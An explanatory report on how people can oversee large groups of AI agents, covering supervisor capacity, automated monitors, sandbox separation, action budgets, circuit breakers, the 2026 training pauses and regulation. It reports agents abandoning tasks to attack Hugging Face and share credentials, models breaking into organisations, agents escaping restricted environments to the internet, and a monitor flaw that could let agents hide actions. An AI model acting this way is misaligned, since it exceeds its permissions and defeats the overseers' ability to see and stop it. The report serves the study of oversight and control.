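If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 30 ÷ 3 + 1 = 11 agents. While the person helps one, the other ten keep working, and each gets its turn as its 30 minutes run out. At that rate, the 1,200 agents of July would have needed 110 people on duty at all times, or a staff of about 460 working 40-hour weeks.

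The formula gives an upper limit because it is calculated for a supervisor who is busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The other changes in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Agents per person | People for 1,200 agents |
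| --- | --- | --- |
| The formula as it stands | 11 | 110 |
| Supervisor busy at most 70% of the time | 7 | 172 |
| Attention time doubles to 6 minutes | 6 | 200 |
| Agents can work alone for only 10 minutes | 4 | 300 |

Attention time tends to rise with the size of the group. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides it into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots.

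People also misjudge how long a machine can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates a robot's real ability to work unattended from its supervisor's estimate of it, and finds that the two most common fan-out models are too optimistic. The misjudgement could be worse with AI agents. In Olsen and Wood's simulations, a simple robot stops when it hits a tree, and the supervisor can see that it has stopped. But an agent that has left its task and is breaking into another company's servers looks as busy as one doing its job.

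The estimate fails most badly when many agents need help at the same time, because fan-out assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If all 11 agents hit the same fault at once, the last waits half an hour for attention, and a problem that doubles every 5 minutes will by then have grown 64-fold. When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times to the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator in their simulation fell by up to 67 per cent. It fell by 36 per cent even with a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions. The largest delays came from operators not realising that a drone needed them. Those drones were independent of one another, unlike copies of one model reading the same message board.

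A single action, such as stopping every agent, may deal with all of a shared fault, but only if someone recognises that the fault is shared.

One person has nevertheless directed a hundred robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports on DARPA field exercises in which commanders completed their missions, although their estimated workload often passed the threshold for overload. According to Oregon State University, a commander managed this by picking a "play" for the group and making small adjustments, as a quarterback does, rather than steering individual vehicles. This is good evidence that one person can command a large group of machines that carry out the plan. The exercises provide little evidence about the separate job of checking whether any machine is departing from it.

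### Machines that watch the agents

OpenAI's approach is to automate most of the monitoring. After the July incident it called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system OpenAI was building. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

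This rule makes stopping the default. In July OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert to start a shutdown, but the new targets allow about an hour from the first suspicion. Agents can still do a lot in an hour. The first agents on the July message board posted nearly 1,200 messages in three hours, or about 400 an hour. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the wait for a human decision.

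False alarms limit how far a company can go in this direction. Suppose a system checks a billion agent decisions a month, roughly what Anthropic reported for August, and wrongly raises its most serious alert once per million decisions. That makes 1,000 false alarms a month, or about 33 a day. If each took 30 minutes to handle, staff would spend more than 16 hours a day on them. If each triggered an automatic shutdown, work would be interrupted about 33 times a day.

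In July, OpenAI already had software that read its models' chains of thought, but did not run it on the tests that led to the attack. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

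OpenAI reports that its monitors do very well on the July records. But it had already used findings from the investigation to improve how they catch this kind of behaviour, so the records are an easy test compared with misbehaviour that nobody has studied yet.

The supervising program may also share the agents' faults. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Wijk and colleagues used AI analysts built on one of the attacking models. The researchers had days to catch the analysts' errors and still missed some for a while, whereas a live monitor would have only minutes.

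Mixing models may help. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, researchers at NTT Research and Harvard gave each AI agent a small piece of a country's flag and asked the group to name the country. The paper reports that teams of eight did best when they combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, because one model relied more on what it saw and the other considered more alternative readings. Identifying flags is a very different task from detecting an intrusion, but the result supports using a monitor that is a different model from the agents it watches.

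Reid and colleagues warn that certain oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last. Reading chains of thought is probably one such technique, since it requires models to keep writing down their reasoning in a form that others can follow.

In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

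### Limits on the group itself

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) proposes outlawing large swarms. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks human oversight works for perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that even a team of people could not keep track of more. His figure is a judgement, but it is close to the 11 in the fan-out example. He notes that OpenAI recently used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The company announced a solution but could not rule out that the agents had seen private data belonging to a researcher who was close to solving the problem.

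That case shows why Davenport wants a cap, but also a drawback, since a limit of ten would have ruled the project out. A cap also needs a definition of a group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not formally a swarm, because OpenAI had started them as separate agents with separate tasks. A useful cap would have to count every agent that can influence another, including through a shared file or service.

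Separating agents' memory and networks would deal with this more directly. If OpenAI had divided the 1,200 agents into 120 sealed cells of ten, an agent that found login details could have passed them to only nine others. Keeping the cells sealed is difficult, however. During a pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said the agents had escaped, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

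An action budget limits how many actions agents can take before a person must renew their permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites an early analysis in which Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That is about 25 for each of the roughly 700 attackers, so a budget of 100 actions per agent would not have stopped them. A budget of 1,000 actions for the whole group would have run out in about three and a half hours at the average rate.

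In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) instead propose a budget for mistakes. Engineers who run large websites often decide in advance how much failure they will accept, and stop making risky changes once they reach that limit. The framework applies this to agents' decisions. Suppose a company accepts 100 bad decisions a week and finds 80 by Tuesday. It would then make the agents ask for approval more often until the budget recovers. The weakness is that only the mistakes someone finds count against the budget.

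The last option is a circuit breaker on messages between agents. If each message prompts 1.2 more on average, the exchange keeps growing, but blocking a quarter of messages reduces that average to 0.9 and the exchange dies out. The limit can be far stricter for agents that are supposed to work alone. At the average rate of its first three hours, the July board would have reached a limit of 100 messages in about 15 minutes. But the agents were writing on a service for distributing software, so a breaker on OpenAI's approved messaging tool would not have counted those messages.

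| Measure | How far developers or researchers have tested it |
| --- | --- |
| Cap on group size | Experiments on how well groups perform, but not on whether a cap makes them safer |
| Separated memory and networks | OpenAI's agents broke through in September, and it repaired the flaws they found |
| Action or error budget | In use for trading limits and websites, but no public test on a large group of agents |
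| Breaker on messages | No public test on a large group of agents |

Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms behind their framework in large companies, but their published studies do not measure whether an error budget prevents harm. The studies survey past failures, 22 tools for managing agents and 35 deployments. None of the tools fully covered group behaviour, and every deployment fell in the lowest band of the researchers' own maturity scale. The scores come from public information, so a company that kept its controls private would have scored badly.

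Who can impose these limits depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation runs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet. A single owner can set any limit it likes. A shared marketplace could write a circuit breaker into its rules, as stock exchanges did. On the open internet, no one has the authority to halt everybody's agents at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in an environment run by one organisation and ended up on the open internet.

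### The pauses of 2026

When these measures failed or did not exist yet, developers stopped training. OpenAI attributed its first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety policy. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and later allowed some of this work to resume under tighter controls. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and described its own pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

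| Pause | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | New work on security and alignment |
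| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, without internet access for training |

OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The September pause followed an escape in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the escape to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India dated it to 20 September at the time. Counting back 11 days from 1 October also puts the start of the pause at 20 September.

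If the later date is right, OpenAI responded within about a day, compared with more than eight days in July. But managers ordered these pauses after agents had already got out. No preset limit triggered them, so they were not circuit breakers. The company itself also decided when its repairs were good enough to start again. The pauses slowed the development of new models but not the agents, which could act as fast as before when training resumed, although with less access and more monitoring.

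### Do any of the new rules limit speed?

METR wants companies to log every serious case of agents acting against their users' intentions, and independent researchers to investigate the worst. It had documented 44 such cases by May 2026. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That would supply the comparison missing from OpenAI's account of July. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An investigation can explain a failure and help prevent another, but it cannot slow down a system that is already running.

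In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: embedding evaluators in AI companies, where they could notice problems sooner, then industry coordination on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators would not limit how fast agents act. Industry coordination might slow the development of new models, but a slowly developed model can still act very fast.

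On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Its voluntary commitments cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. They do not limit how fast a system may act, and they do not require a company to be able to stop it within a given time.

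The EU AI Act sets no speed limit either, but it comes closest. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems by people who, in Telukunta and colleagues' summary, can genuinely interpret, intervene and override. A system that always finishes before anyone can intervene would be hard to defend under that requirement. Telukunta and colleagues want to turn the duty into a test based on Ashby's law, which would require the supervisors' range of responses, multiplied by whatever their tools add, to at least match the range of things the agents might do at their busiest. The idea is sensible, but either range would be hard to measure.

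The duty will also start later than August 2026, the date Telukunta and colleagues give. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. The duty might not have covered the July agents anyway, because OpenAI was running an internal test and most of the agents were copies of a model it never meant to release.

A rule could limit speed by requiring operators to show, in a drill, that they can stop a system before it does irreversible harm. An operator could then comply by responding faster or by slowing the system down.

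### Would slowing down hand the race to faster rivals?

The usual objection to these controls is that a company or country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. How serious this is depends on how much delay the controls cause. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, using an extra 20 per cent for monitoring puts it about three months behind a rival that does no monitoring. OpenAI's delay would be shorter, because its 20 per cent applies only to the computing power it monitors. Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI's two pauses held up important training for a total of 25 days, and staff had to leave other work to make repairs.

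A rival with more agents may also gain less than it hopes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that adding agents helps solve many problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones, and that the gains can shrink very quickly. In the flag experiment, accuracy began to fall beyond about 16 agents, according to Under30CEO's *More AI Agents Won’t Necessarily Make Enterprise AI Smarter, Study Finds*. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues go further in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, arguing that AI developers should embrace limits on resources instead of treating them as obstacles.

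These arguments have gaps. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like, and the Navier–Stokes project suggests that some hard problems suit a very large group, although nobody has shown that a smaller one would have failed. Solving many problems faster may also be what a competitor wants.

The objection is strongest where a few seconds decide the outcome, as in trading or a cyberattack. A company that slows down alone will probably lose, and criminals will ignore any agreement. But a company doesn't have to slow every action equally. An agent that takes 100 one-minute actions finishes in 100 minutes if none needs approval. If it has to wait 20 minutes for a person to approve each action that would be hard to reverse, the job takes 120 minutes with one such action and 300 with ten. A developer that designs the work so that these actions are rare can therefore keep a person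 in charge of them and lose little speed.
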